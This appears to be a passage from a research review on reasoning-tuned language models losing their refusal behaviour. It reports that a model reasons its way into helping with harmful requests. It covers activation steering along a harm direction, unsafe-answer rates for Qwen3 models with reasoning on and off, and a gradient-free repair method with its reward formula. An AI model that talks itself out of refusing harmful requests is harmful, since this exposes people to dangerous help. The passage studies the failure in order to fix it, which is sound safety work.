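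The model's arguments for helping also seem to matter. After the model wrote them, its activations fell along a second direction, which represents how harmful it perceives a request to be. When the researchers steered the model back along this direction immediately after the argument, it could refuse again. Yang and colleagues had left open whether their steered model still recognised harm when it complied. s1.1-7B seems to recognise harm at first, but less so as it reasons.

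Running s1.1-7B with an empty reasoning span would show how much of the loss of refusal comes from its new weights and how much from the reasoning. The researchers limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, so their test could not detect whether a model would have returned to its objections later.

Yong and Bach report that adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised refusal above 95% on safety benchmarks and preserved performance on reasoning tasks. Yin and colleagues got a similar effect with the 700 examples they selected.

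### A repair tested with reasoning on

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, examined the loss of safety and a way to restore it. They first compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on, using one response per prompt and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe final answers. The last column includes only prompts to which the model gave a final answer in both modes.

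| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase on shared prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | 1.7 |

All four models gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on, as Yan and colleagues had found. In the 8B model, the increase was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.0535). The results don't show clearly how the effect depends on model size, because the researchers compressed the weights of the two larger models to 4 bits but not those of the two smaller ones.

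When the judge also counted unsafe content in the reasoning, the increases were larger, at 5.2 to 13.4 points. Part of that comes from the measure, because when a model writes no reasoning, the judge has only the answer to check.

The researchers then tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small open model trained for reasoning. Their method, ESPG, doesn't compute gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their responses, and combines the changes into an update g that favours the ones that scored well. The new weights are

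θ_new = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ_start)

Here α is the step size. The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values, with a strength set by λ, to help protect the model's ability to reason.

For a harmful request, a judge graded the answer and the reasoning separately from 1, for a refusal or no real help, to 5, for complete help. The reward was

r = 0.75 × (5 − answer grade)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − reasoning grade)/4

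A model that refused after working out in full how to meet the request would get grades of 1 and 5 and a reward of 0.75. For a benign request, the reward depended on how helpful the answer was. The researchers used only 30 training prompts, half of them benign. They trained the model with a system prompt instructing it to refuse harmful requests and help with benign ones, then removed the system prompt for the test.

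On 200 harmful prompts with eight responses to each, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on 200 math problems barely changed (93.0% to 92.5%). Without the term that limits changes to the weights, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no improvement.

The evidence for the repair is preliminary. It comes from one training run, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge in both training and testing. The researchers had also checked earlier versions of the method on the same 200 prompts. They did not test whether the repaired model refused benign requests more often, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests overall.

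Latif and colleagues trained the model with reasoning on and report results only in that mode, so we can't calculate persistence. The repair carried over from prompts with the safety instruction to prompts without it, but this doesn't show whether it would carry over to answers without reasoning. A quarter of the reward for harmful requests came from the reasoning text. If the repair worked mainly by changing that text, it could lose much of its effect with reasoning off. It would be more likely to work in both modes if it changed how the model responds at the end of the prompt.

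Testing the repair in both modes would also require separating refusals from missing answers. In an earlier test of the unrepaired model, the researchers recorded a final answer for only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model hadn't refused any more prompts. If the model nearly always answered with reasoning off, that mode could look less safe just because fewer answers were missing.
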